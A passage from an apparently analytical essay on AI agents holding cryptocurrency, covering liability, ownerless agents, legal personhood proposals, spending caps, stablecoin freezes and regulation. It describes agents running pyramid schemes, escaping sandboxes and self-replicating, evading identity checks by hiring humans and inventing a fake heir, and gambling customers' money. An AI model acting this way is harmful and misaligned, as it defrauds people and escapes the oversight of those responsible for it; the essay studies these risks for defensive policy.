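Sealed keys block seizure of the agent's funds, but a court can still order a known deployer to pay damages from other money. If the deployer is anonymous, a stablecoin issuer may be able to freeze what the agent holds, but the court can't reach the deployer's own money.

Abandoning an agent doesn't end its deployer's responsibility, but the deployer's death may end it in practice. Suppose a deployer dies, the executor distributes the estate within two years, and the agent defrauds someone five years later. The heirs did not deploy the agent and may never have known about it. The victim would probably struggle to recover anything from them, even if the heirs had a claim to the tokens in the agent's wallet.

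*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses a story set in 2030 to show how copying can make it hard to tell who is responsible for an AI's actions. A householder lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults models from several other companies. Three months later FBI agents arrive, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the models no longer exist, and no company admits to running the copy that approved the connection.

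Better records would help, but Arbel and colleagues point out that anyone who uses or builds agents risks liability, and so would prefer that their agents' actions be hard to trace. Copying an agent is also far easier than stealing a human identity or setting up a shell company.

### Agents that outlive their deployers

What happens to an agent after its deployer dies is still mostly speculation. Hu and Fangting explore it through an invented technical standard, ERC-42424, which imitates a real Ethereum proposal but is dated February 2035. They compare an agent without a deployer to a feral animal, which keeps the abilities it developed under human care but no longer has an owner who answers for it. The same thing happens if the deployer loses the keys, or if the members of an organisation run by vote gradually stop voting.

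Hu and Fangting consider three responses to an agent that no owner controls. Terminating it may be impossible because it runs on systems with no off switch. Emancipating it leaves nobody responsible. The fictional standard therefore requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. Once the owner's death is confirmed, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If nobody does, registered humans vote for a new steward, and if too few vote, the agent passes into common ownership.

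They then look for ways to cheat this system, playing both sides in dialogue with language models. A thief could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead. Someone who profits from an ownerless agent could hide a real death. Worst of all, a rule that automatically transfers a valuable agent when its owner dies gives the heir a reason to kill the owner. More witnesses and a waiting period would make false declarations harder. But in the last round of the dialogue, the agent hires people to pass identity checks on its behalf and becomes its own owner by inventing a human heir.

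This exercise shows which loopholes are possible, but not how likely they are. Many deployers could avoid the problem by giving a relative or lawyer a backup key to a smart account. The comparison with wildlife still raises a practical concern, because the law often lets people acquire a wild animal by capturing it. If the same rule applied to ownerless agents, bounty hunters would have a reason to find them and take control, and also to break into agents whose owners were merely inattentive.

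In *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, Hu and Long (2026) imagine someone who wants an agent to continue after they die. People can draft instructions for such an agent on the project's working website, but the site never activates one. One participant wanted the agent to keep retouching old social media photos, so as not to "look worse dead than I did alive". Another imagined grandchildren sending the agent cryptocurrency as an offering to an ancestor, and the agent spending it on its own upkeep.

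In this design the agent spends no more than the yield on its treasury, so it might never run out of money, like the agent in the earlier example that lives off $175,000. People can already leave money in a trust, but a trust depends on trustees who can use their judgement, and the rule against perpetuities traditionally limited how long the dead could control property. Hu and Long recall that Franz Kafka asked Max Brod to burn his manuscripts. *The Trial* exists because Brod refused, but an agent that nobody could override would have burned the manuscripts.

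Blycha and colleagues propose cutting off an agent that has lost its principal. The agent would lose its authority when its credential expires or when it goes too long without making contact, and every participating service would then refuse to deal with it. This would limit new harm, at least among those services, but would not determine who pays for harm already done. Blycha and colleagues leave open whether the law should ever recognise such an agent as a person.

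### Three kinds of harm

Marino and Juels argue that agents with access to cryptocurrency can cause harm in ways that agents with ordinary money cannot. Their argument, which they first published in 2025 and have since revised, starts from four properties of blockchains:

- **Sovereignty:** no bank or government can generally stop a transfer or close an account.
- **Immutability:** nobody can reverse a settled transfer or, in most cases, delete a smart contract.
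- **Pseudonymity:** the ledger shows addresses instead of names.
- **Trustless transactions:** a smart contract pays automatically when its conditions are met, so strangers can do business without trusting each other.

In one paper's example, a deployer tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it likes, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The first kind of harm, which the paper calls autonomy, is that nobody can remove the contract, so it can keep attracting victims even after the agent has stopped running.

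They call the second kind anonymity. Investigators may not be able to connect the scheme to the agent, so they cannot shut the agent down before it starts another. They may not even realise that software is behind the scheme, which makes it hard to know how common such schemes are.

The third kind, automaticity, concerns the agent's helpers. People who would never trust an unknown criminal might work for a smart contract that is certain to pay. In the example, the agent offers an automatic reward for a crime. Other helpers could be innocent, such as a company that sells computing power without knowing who the customer is. Allen and colleagues describe how such a contract might use an AI model to check news reports for evidence that someone had committed the crime. They note that this also offers a defence, because the model can refuse.

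Marino and Juels list three objections to their own argument. The first is that the four properties have gaps. Exchanges can identify customers who convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, and the public ledger can reveal people's identities. Even immutability has exceptions. In 2016 Ethereum's users changed the network to stop one rogue contract, though Hu and Fangting note that this was contentious and involved the whole network. These gaps reduce the harms but don't remove them, because an agent that holds bitcoin and never converts it is unaffected by most of the gaps.

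Another objection is that people exaggerate how often AI systems err or misbehave, and that better training may solve the problem. The last objection is that human criminals already run pyramid schemes on blockchains, so agents would only commit crimes that people already commit. Marino and Juels reply that agents can operate on a much larger scale, make unexpected mistakes and pursue intermediate goals that nobody gave them.

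The objection that these harms are not new seems partly right, because everything in the example could happen with a human in charge. But the police can arrest a human fraudster, and the fear of arrest deters others. The difference is greatest when no person is left to punish. This is a narrower claim than saying that all agents with cryptocurrency create new kinds of harm.

### Agents that nobody can shut down

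Allen and colleagues describe two ways an unstoppable autonomous agent could arise. Someone could deploy an agent meant to keep running, perhaps maliciously, or an ordinary agent could escape its restricted environment and copy itself elsewhere. The two cases raise different liability problems. A malicious deployer is clearly to blame but will try to hide. The operator of an escaped agent may be easy to find, but may also have taken every reasonable precaution.

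Their survey, for the academic Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), also sets out how close existing models are. METR found that the length of tasks leading agents can complete alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In tests by Pan and colleagues, models created a live, separate copy of themselves on the same machine. Copying to outside servers was harder. Black and colleagues found that models could rent servers and write programs that spread themselves, but could not complete the whole process and had particular difficulty with identity checks.

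More capable models have appeared since those tests, so the results do not show what the best models of late 2026 can do. Identity checks stop an agent only when a company requires them. Hu and Long note that Venice.ai already sells access to AI models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. An agent that could pay might therefore avoid the step that stopped the models in the tests.

"Unstoppable" is also a matter of degree. The agent still needs electricity, hardware and money, and it stops if all its hosts switch it off. Allen and colleagues worry that on decentralised infrastructure no single party has the authority or ability to make every host do so, and they list reliable detection and shutdown as an unsolved research problem.

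### An actor with nothing to lose

The threat of paying damages normally encourages people to be careful, but it has less effect on someone who has too little money to pay. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Steven Shavell analysed it in 1986 with people and firms in mind, and his reasoning also applies to AI agents.

Suppose an agent's business has a 2% chance each year of causing $50,000 of harm, and a $300 safety check would reduce the chance to 1%. The check prevents $500 of harm on average, so it is worth buying. But an agent with only $1,000 can lose no more than $1,000. The check saves it just $10 a year, so an agent that cares only about its balance will skip it. In general, such an agent takes a precaution only if:

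*c* < (*p* − *q*) × min(*A*, *L*)

Here *c* is the cost of the precaution, *p* and *q* are the chances of harm without and with it, *L* is the size of the harm, and *A* is the amount a court can take from the agent. In the example, *A* must exceed $30,000 for the check to be worthwhile to the agent. Money in a sealed wallet doesn't count towards *A*, so a rich agent can have as little reason to take the precaution as a poor one.

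The agent may also run businesses that should not exist. If this one earns $600 a year, that is less than the average harm without the check, and less than the combined cost of the check and the harm that remains with it. Anyone who had to pay for all the harm would close the business, but the agent expects to lose only $20 a year in damages and keep the other $580.

Large gambles become attractive for the same reason. Suppose the agent also manages $50,000 for customers and keeps any profit. It can make a bet with a 10% chance of winning $100,000 and a 90% chance of losing the customers' money. On average, the bet loses $35,000. But the agent loses only its own $1,000 if the bet fails, so its average gain of $10,000 outweighs its average loss of $900, leaving it $9,100 ahead.

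A company without assets has the same incentives, but its managers may fear prison or a ruined reputation. It is less certain whether agents would respond to money at all. Arbel and colleagues argue that they would, because an agent needs computing power for almost any goal, and a fine reduces how much it can buy. But a language model may be careful because of its training, regardless of what it could lose, or careless because it misread a balance. The incentive argument applies best to agents that plan ahead and manage their own budgets, and equally well to deployers, who can choose to give a risky agent very little money.

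### Four proposals

Under **strict liability for deployers**, a deployer would pay for any harm the agent caused, however careful the deployer had been. A deployer with enough money would then buy the $300 check. Arbel and colleagues object that liability for harm a deployer could not practicably have prevented deters nothing, but a deployer can still respond to it by not running the agent, or by giving it less money and fewer powers.

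The more serious objection is that the rule gives deployers a financial reason to stay anonymous. If an identifiable deployer expects to pay $1,000 a year in damages, and anonymity reduces the chance of being found to one in ten, staying anonymous saves an expected $900 a year. Qu and colleagues similarly expect regulation to discourage law-abiding deployers more than those who act from ideology or malice.

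The law could instead give agents limited legal personality, so that victims could sue the agent itself and collect from its assets. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares this to maritime law. Ships can cause great harm while their owners are far away, so if an owner doesn't appear in court, the court can seize the ship or its cargo and sell it. A court could likewise seize an agent's operating funds, without having to claim that the agent is conscious. But courts can seize a ship when it enters a harbour, and they may never have a similar opportunity with an agent whose keys are sealed.

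Another objection is that the agent's legal personality could shield the people behind it from liability. A company could assign its riskiest work to an agent with $1,000 and keep the profits elsewhere. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that victims might be left with worthless claims against agents that have no assets, although compulsory insurance could help. An insurer that could verify the safety check would charge about $500 a year less for an agent that used it, so the agent would have a reason to spend the $300. Qu and colleagues would require insurance or a bond and keep some liability for people who enable or benefit from the agent. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) accepts that companies could be designed for AI systems if necessary, but says any limit on liability should be transparent.

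According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), the European Union has withdrawn both its proposal for "electronic personhood" and its AI Liability Directive. The paper also cites the legal scholar Baeyaert, who favours limited recognition in specific fields, with humans ultimately liable.

The law professor Shawn Bayern argues that existing American company law may already give software something close to legal personality. A founder sets up a limited liability company and signs an agreement that the company will act as a particular program directs. The founder then leaves, and the company continues to exist without members. The company can own the agent's assets and be sued by people the agent harms.

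This would improve on a wallet that nobody admits to owning, because a company is publicly registered and a state can dissolve it. But the method relies on a generous reading of laws written for human businesses, and many of those laws dissolve a company that goes too long without members. Arbel and colleagues report a broader objection from Lynn LoPucki, who wants to ban companies run by algorithms. LoPucki expects such companies to be useful mainly for crime and to register wherever the rules are weakest.

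Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have argued that AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue, because an AI that could gain from trade and lose from conflict would have more reason to cooperate with people. Their more cautious 2026 proposal, with Arbel, would create "algorithmic corporations", or A-corps, which AI systems would run and identifiable humans would own. The company would hold title to the assets, the AI would control them, and the human owners would receive the benefit.

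An A-corp would act through a digital key. The AI that manages it could give each of its copies a limited permission, such as to make purchases of up to $100. Anything done with a valid permission would count as the company's act, so a court would not need to decide how many agents were involved. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to become more coherent over time, because if an AI manager shared its key with agents pursuing other goals, its company would lose money and eventually go out of business.

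The same competition would favour companies that accumulate wealth, and this is the main objection to giving AI systems property. In Korinek's model, humans survive competition with machines if they keep all the income from land and other fixed resources. Human ownership of A-corps is meant to keep that income with humans, but owners who merely approve whatever the AI manager suggests might have little real power. An agent could also recruit a fake owner, as in Hu and Fangting's story.

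The proposals differ most in what a victim would recover. Suppose an agent causes $50,000 of harm and a court can reach only $1,000 of its assets. Suppose also that the second and third rules in the table require a $10,000 bond.

| Rule | If the deployer is known and can pay | If the deployer is missing or has no money |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for the deployer | $50,000 | At most $1,000 |
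| Limited personality with a bond | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| The same, with the deployer liable for the rest | $50,000 | $11,000 |
| Company without members | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| A-corp with limited liability | $1,000, or more if a court holds the owner liable | $1,000 |

Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps, but they are open to changing it. On these numbers, a bond combined with liability for the deployer protects victims best, but it would also cost honest deployers the most. An anonymous deployer has a reason to post a bond only if the agent needs one to do business.

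## Where limits can be placed on agents' assets

To hold and spend money, an agent normally relies on several companies besides its deployer, and each can refuse, delay or freeze a payment. The table traces the money from the agent's account to the computing power it buys.

| Control point | Who acts | What the limit does | Cost to honest users | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart account or provider's wallet | The deployer | Caps spending and restricts recipients | Some useful payments fail or wait | Agents whose deployers set no limits |
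| Payment facilitator | The company that runs it | Refuses to submit a payment | Mistaken refusals, and checks that cost more than a tiny payment is worth | Trading, and payments sent another way |
| Stablecoin issuer | The issuer, often on a court's order | Freezes the tokens at an address | Innocent holders can lose access to their money | Bitcoin and other assets without an issuer |
| Bridge | The bridge's operator | Delays or stops transfers between networks | Large transfers take longer | Money that stays on one network |
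| Exchange | The exchange | Identifies customers and holds back suspicious withdrawals | Less privacy, and some delays | Money that never passes through an exchange |
| Sellers of computing and AI models | Cloud and AI companies | Refuse or end the service an agent runs on | Identity checks and mistaken bans | Agents that run an open model on their deployer's own hardware |

### The most a capped account can lose

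Suppose a small company gives an agent $10,000 in USDC to buy data and computing time. The account's code lets the agent spend at most $200 in any 24 hours and pay only five approved sellers. A person has to approve any payment above $50, and approved payments count towards the $200.

An attacker takes control of the agent at 6 p.m. on Friday, and nobody notices until 6 a.m. on Monday, 60 hours later. The agent can spend $200 at once, another $200 after 24 hours and another $200 after 48. If *L* is the limit and *T* is the number of hours before someone stops the agent, the largest loss is:

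*L* × (⌊*T*/24⌋ + 1) = 200 × 3 = $600

The agent could spend at most $600, or 6% of the balance. If the limit instead reset every midnight, the agent could spend $200 on each of four calendar days, or $800. The list of sellers doesn't reduce the maximum, but it makes the attack much less attractive because the money can go only to the five sellers, and an outside thief would get none of it without help from one of them. The company could still end up with $600 worth of data it doesn't need.

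Requiring human approval for payments above $50 doesn't reduce the maximum either, because four payments of $50 reach the daily limit without needing approval. It is useful against a single large mistake, such as a $200 order for the wrong product. If the agent makes 100 payments a month and ten are above $50, approving those ten at two minutes each takes 20 minutes. Approving all 100 would take more than three hours, and the person would probably start approving payments without reading them.

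In some wallets, a transaction can exceed the cap if someone approves it. MetaMask's *Outflow policy* describes an agent wallet that requires two-factor approval for any transaction that would exceed its 24-hour limit. This lets the company make an urgent payment without changing the wallet's rules, but one careless approval could release most of the $10,000.

Permissions the agent granted earlier can also raise the maximum loss. A blockchain allowance lets another contract take tokens from an account later. Circle's agent wallets have caps and approved lists, but Circle warns that these policies don't cancel existing allowances, which the other contract can still use outside Circle's checks. If the agent had left a $2,000 allowance with a trading contract, the company could lose $2,600.

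Circle's wallets allow transfers of up to 100 USDC a month unless the owner sets another limit, so a deployer who leaves the default in place still has some protection. The transfer caps cover only USDC and EURC, Circle's euro stablecoin. Changing a limit requires a code that Circle sends by email, which is a safeguard only if the agent can't read that inbox.

### Coinbase's controls on trading agents

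A cap on payments does little to limit a trading agent's losses, because the agent can lose money on trades without sending any to a stranger. The exchange Coinbase started its service with separate portfolios for agents and promised exact limits later. On 11 November 2026, it addressed the risk of trading losses with new controls for customers who connect agents to their accounts.

A Coinbase customer can now cap the value of each order an agent places and the total value of its orders over a rolling 24 hours. Coinbase checks these limits on its own servers, so neither the agent nor a misleading prompt can change them. EconoTimes' *Coinbase Details Fees and Order Controls for ChatGPT Trading Plugin* (2026) describes another control, a portfolio-loss threshold that stops the agent's trading until the customer turns it back on.

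Suppose a customer has $10,000 in the agent's portfolio and sets a 24-hour spending limit of $1,000. If the agent spends the full $1,000 on a worthless token, the customer loses $1,000 that day. But if the agent already holds $8,000 of a coin that falls by 30%, the customer loses $2,400 even if the agent places no orders. A loss threshold of $1,500 would stop the agent from trading partway through the fall, but the coin could still fall further.

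The spending limits don't apply when an agent closes a position, which makes sense because a cap could trap a customer in a losing trade. If the customer sets no limits, the agent's orders have no cap. Circle's low default seems safer, although a trader who wanted to invest $5,000 on the first day would find it irritating.

The agent cannot withdraw money from Coinbase, which may be the most valuable protection. The one exception is x402, through which it can pay selected data providers up to 5 USDC at a time. The customer can tell the agent how much to spend on research in total, but Coinbase doesn't enforce that instruction. An agent stuck in a loop, buying a $5 report every minute, would spend $300 an hour unless another account control stopped it.

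Coinbase's plugin for ChatGPT requires the customer to approve every order, while its separate connection for automated trading does not.

### Why ordinary payment checks miss agents

Banks and exchanges typically look for large or unusually frequent transfers. Hodge observes that agents' payments are small enough to fall below nearly every value threshold but frequent enough to exceed nearly every count threshold. If an agent makes 50,000 two-cent payments in a day, a check for transfers above $1,000 finds nothing, although the agent has spent $1,000 in total. A check for accounts with more than 100 payments a day flags that agent, but also almost every busy honest one.

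A facilitator could do better by adding up each payer's spending. But if it flagged one in every 1,000 of 50,000 payments and paid someone $5 to review each flagged payment, the reviews would cost $250, a quarter of the money involved. Automatic refusals are cheaper but produce more mistakes. A seller who dislikes one facilitator's rules can also switch to another facilitator.

Exchanges know more about their customers. AlternativeTo's *Coinbase for Agents can manage trading, payments, and execute workflows* reports that Coinbase applies its usual transaction monitoring to agents' payments. But Marino and Juels point out that the growing use of stablecoins may reduce the need to convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money at an exchange. An agent that earns USDC and pays its computing bill in USDC has little reason to use an exchange.

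### What an issuer can freeze

That agent still depends on Circle. Hodge found that $52.47 million of the $52.68 million that moved through x402, or 99.6%, was in USDC. Circle can therefore stop almost any x402 payer by blacklisting its address. An agent that kept enough USDC to cover six weeks' running costs couldn't spend any of it if Circle blacklisted its address.

The same dependence creates a risk for honest agents, because a technical failure or legal dispute at Circle could interrupt nearly all x402 commerce at once. However, the 99.6% figure covers payments rather than savings. An agent could keep most of its wealth in bitcoin and only a few dollars in USDC for bills.

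Issuers have used this power very unevenly. AMLBot's *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025* compares the two largest.

| Stablecoin | Addresses frozen, 2023–2025 | Value frozen | Average per address |
|---|---|---|---|
| USDT (Tether) | 7,268 | $3.29 billion | $453,000 |
| USDC (Circle) | 372 | $109 million | $293,000 |

These averages suggest that freezes mostly serve large cases. Someone whom an agent had cheated out of $50 would be unlikely to get one.

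Issuers can freeze assets quickly, as they did after the theft from Binance in October 2026. *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Circle froze $823 million, more than seven times the total it had frozen in the previous three years, and that Tether froze more than $1.5 billion. TRM's Ari Redbord said the freezes took roughly an hour (EconoTimes, *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds*, 2026).

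The Security Council of Arbitrum, a group with emergency powers over that network, went further and moved stolen assets without the thief's key. Still, *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (Basis Desk, 2026), using Elliptic's figures, implies that about $3.6 billion of the $6.43 billion stolen was not frozen.

Freezing tokens doesn't return them to anyone. An Abu Dhabi court has ordered Circle and 17 other firms to keep the stolen Binance tokens frozen, according to CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026). The US Justice Department is asking a court for permanent ownership of more than $1.1 billion, according to Thompson's *DOJ Seeks Forfeiture of $1.1B in USDC Tied to Binance Hack* (2026).

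Victims with smaller losses can get stuck between these steps. ICIJ's *Crypto giant Circle rebuffed efforts to help scam victims, police say* describes a Wisconsin man who lost about 381,000 USDC to a scam. Circle froze the tokens as soon as a court ordered it to. When a judge later ordered it to cancel them and issue the same amount of new USDC to a different wallet, Circle said it couldn't, and prosecutors accused it of disobeying the court.

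Freezes also affect people who have done nothing wrong. AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets* reports that Circle froze the working accounts of 16 businesses because of a sealed civil lawsuit in New York. One was a bridge's contract, so the freeze could affect customers with no connection to the case. AMLBot, which sells tracing services, argues that a manual check would have caught the mistake. *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) likewise notes that hackers didn't own all the wallets the issuers targeted after that theft.

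Getting off a blacklist is difficult. *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide from the law firm EMM Legal, says Tether has removed 3.6% of the addresses it has ever blacklisted. Some of the rest may belong to innocent holders who can't afford a challenge. An agent would have particular trouble, because it can't bring a case itself and its owner might not learn of the freeze until the agent's server shut down.

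### Cutting off what an agent needs to run

An agent with a million dollars can do nothing if nobody sells it computing power or access to a model. A company can end an agent's service without finding its money, so this limit works whether the agent holds bitcoin or USDC. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities, but it did so to protect against foreign cyberattacks and misuse of AI, not to control agents' wealth.

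Marino and Juels recommend that AI developers test what a model can do with blockchains before releasing it, and ensure that any smart contract an agent creates has a kill switch. A kill switch would have stopped the pyramid scheme in their example, but honest users of the contract would have to trust whoever controlled it.

Some companies have blocked agents. Daodu (2026) reports in *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* that Amazon blocked Muse, a shopping agent from Meta, and that JPMorgan Chase has barred outside agents from customers' accounts. Meta replied that users approve every Muse transaction, but Amazon has no way to check this. Such bans protect the company but disadvantage customers who find agents useful, including some who struggle to use websites themselves.

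### What the rules require

Financial rules that apply to agents' money mostly regulate the companies that handle it.

| Rule | Who must comply | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| GENIUS Act (United States, signed July 2025) | Stablecoin issuers | Hold safe reserves for every coin, publish monthly reports, fight money laundering, and be able to freeze or destroy coins on a lawful order |
| Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, MiCA (European Union, fully applied since December 2024) | Stablecoin issuers, exchanges and other crypto service providers | Obtain authorisation. Issuers of single-currency coins must also redeem them at face value |
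| Standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body against money laundering | Governments, which write them into national law | License or register crypto businesses, and make them identify customers and pass on sender and recipient details |

The GENIUS Act takes effect by 18 January 2027 and gave regulators until July 2026 to write detailed rules. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed application procedures for banks' subsidiaries in December 2025, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed broader rules on reserves and redemption in February 2026. Under the Act, a freezing order must identify the coins or accounts with reasonable precision and be open to appeal. These safeguards matter to honest deployers, although the case of the 16 businesses suggests that an appeal may come too late to prevent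 harm.

MiCA also caps the use of stablecoins tied to a foreign currency. An issuer must stop issuing such a coin if payments within one EU currency area average more than a million a day and are worth more than €200 million a day. TRM's figures for x402 work out to about 400,000 payments a day worldwide, worth around $110,000. Agents could therefore exceed the limit on the number of payments long before they approached the limit on value, and the cap applies only when payments exceed both.

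The FATF allows countries to apply lighter checks to transfers below $1,000 or €1,000, which would include nearly every x402 payment. EU law has no such threshold when both sides use a service provider. In its 2021 guidance, the FATF advised that people who control or sufficiently influence an apparently decentralised service may still count as its provider. The FATF's standards do not directly cover a transfer between two private wallets, and it is unclear whether they cover a facilitator, which submits payments without holding the money.

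None of these rules restricts how much an agent may own. Measures aimed at agents themselves are mostly voluntary. Singapore's framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises companies to restrict what their agents can access and to have a person approve important actions. A company that followed this advice might build something much like the capped account above.

### Proposals aimed at agents' wealth

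**Registration** would link each agent to a responsible person. Proof, an identity company in Boston, has built a version called x401, which lets a website require an agent identity that Proof has checked against a government document. Daodu describes it as a way to persuade companies such as Amazon to let agents in. Registration would reduce privacy, since someone buying a two-cent weather forecast might have to show a passport. A government could require it only above, say, $10,000 of payments a month. That would spare small users, but the payments TRM attributes to all agents combined barely reach that amount. The requirement would also have to cover ordinary scripts, or rely on deployers to admit they were using AI.

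**Bonds** would set money aside for people whom an agent harms, regardless of who is legally liable. If the money could otherwise earn 5%, a $10,000 bond costs $500 a year in lost earnings. For the agent that earned $30 a day and spent $24, that would be about 23% of its $2,190 annual profit. For an agent with $50 to spend on forecasts, the bond would be 200 times its balance. Insurance would tie up less money, but insurers need data on how often agents cause harm, and little exists.

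**A tax on holdings** could slow accumulation more than a tax on everyone's income. If agents' wealth grows at a rate *a* and other people's at *h*, the annual tax that keeps the agents' share constant is:

τ = 1 − (1 + *h*)/(1 + *a*)

With growth of 10% and 5%, as in the earlier example, the tax would be about 4.5% of the agents' wealth each year. If the agents' wealth grew by 20% instead of 10%, the tax would have to be 12.5%. Such a tax would be harsh on a person who uses an agent to manage retirement savings. The owner could avoid it by taking the money back, which may be a good result if the aim is to keep wealth under human control. The tax is hardest to collect from ownerless assets, whose accumulation worries people most.

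Tomašev and colleagues consider it worth exploring **a separate currency** for agents, which would partly insulate everyone else's money from agents' trading. Suppose agents hold 100 million credits worth a dollar each, and an exchange office converts at most $1 million a day. In a panic, agents could convert at most 1% of their credits on the first day, so they would have much less money with which to disrupt human markets.

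However, an honest deployer at the back of the queue might wait 100 days, and each holder would have a reason to join the queue before the others. The barrier could therefore protect outsiders while making runs more likely inside it. It would also be hard to introduce now, since agents already use USDC and sellers accept it. Tomašev and colleagues expect decisions about such barriers to differ by sector. Riskier sectors may require tests in a sealed market first.

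### Is it too early for limits?

Most of these proposals may well be excessive. Agents that pass TRM's strict test move $5,000 to $11,000 a month, or at most $132,000 a year. A facilitator that hired one compliance officer for $100,000 could spend nearly as much as all those payments are worth in a year. Large companies could afford that more easily than small developers, so early rules might leave the market to a few firms. Lawmakers could also regulate the wrong thing, since x402 dates only from May 2025.

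Judging by payments alone, governments seem to have time to measure agents' activity before they legislate, even though laws take years to write. The European Commission proposed MiCA, the EU's crypto-asset regulation, in September 2020, and it did not fully apply until the end of 2024. If agents' payments doubled every six months for four years, roughly as long as MiCA took, $10,000 a month would grow to only about $2.6 million a month.

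Trading is different because customers can already connect agents to brokerage accounts whose balances TRM's figures exclude, and the automated vaults that ASPERN tracks hold billions of dollars. Limits on orders and losses are worth having on those accounts today, and a careful owner can set them in little more than a few minutes. Governments could require providers to set a low default limit that owners can raise. They could also write registration or bond requirements now that apply only above a high threshold, so that small deployers pay nothing unless their agents' assets exceed it.
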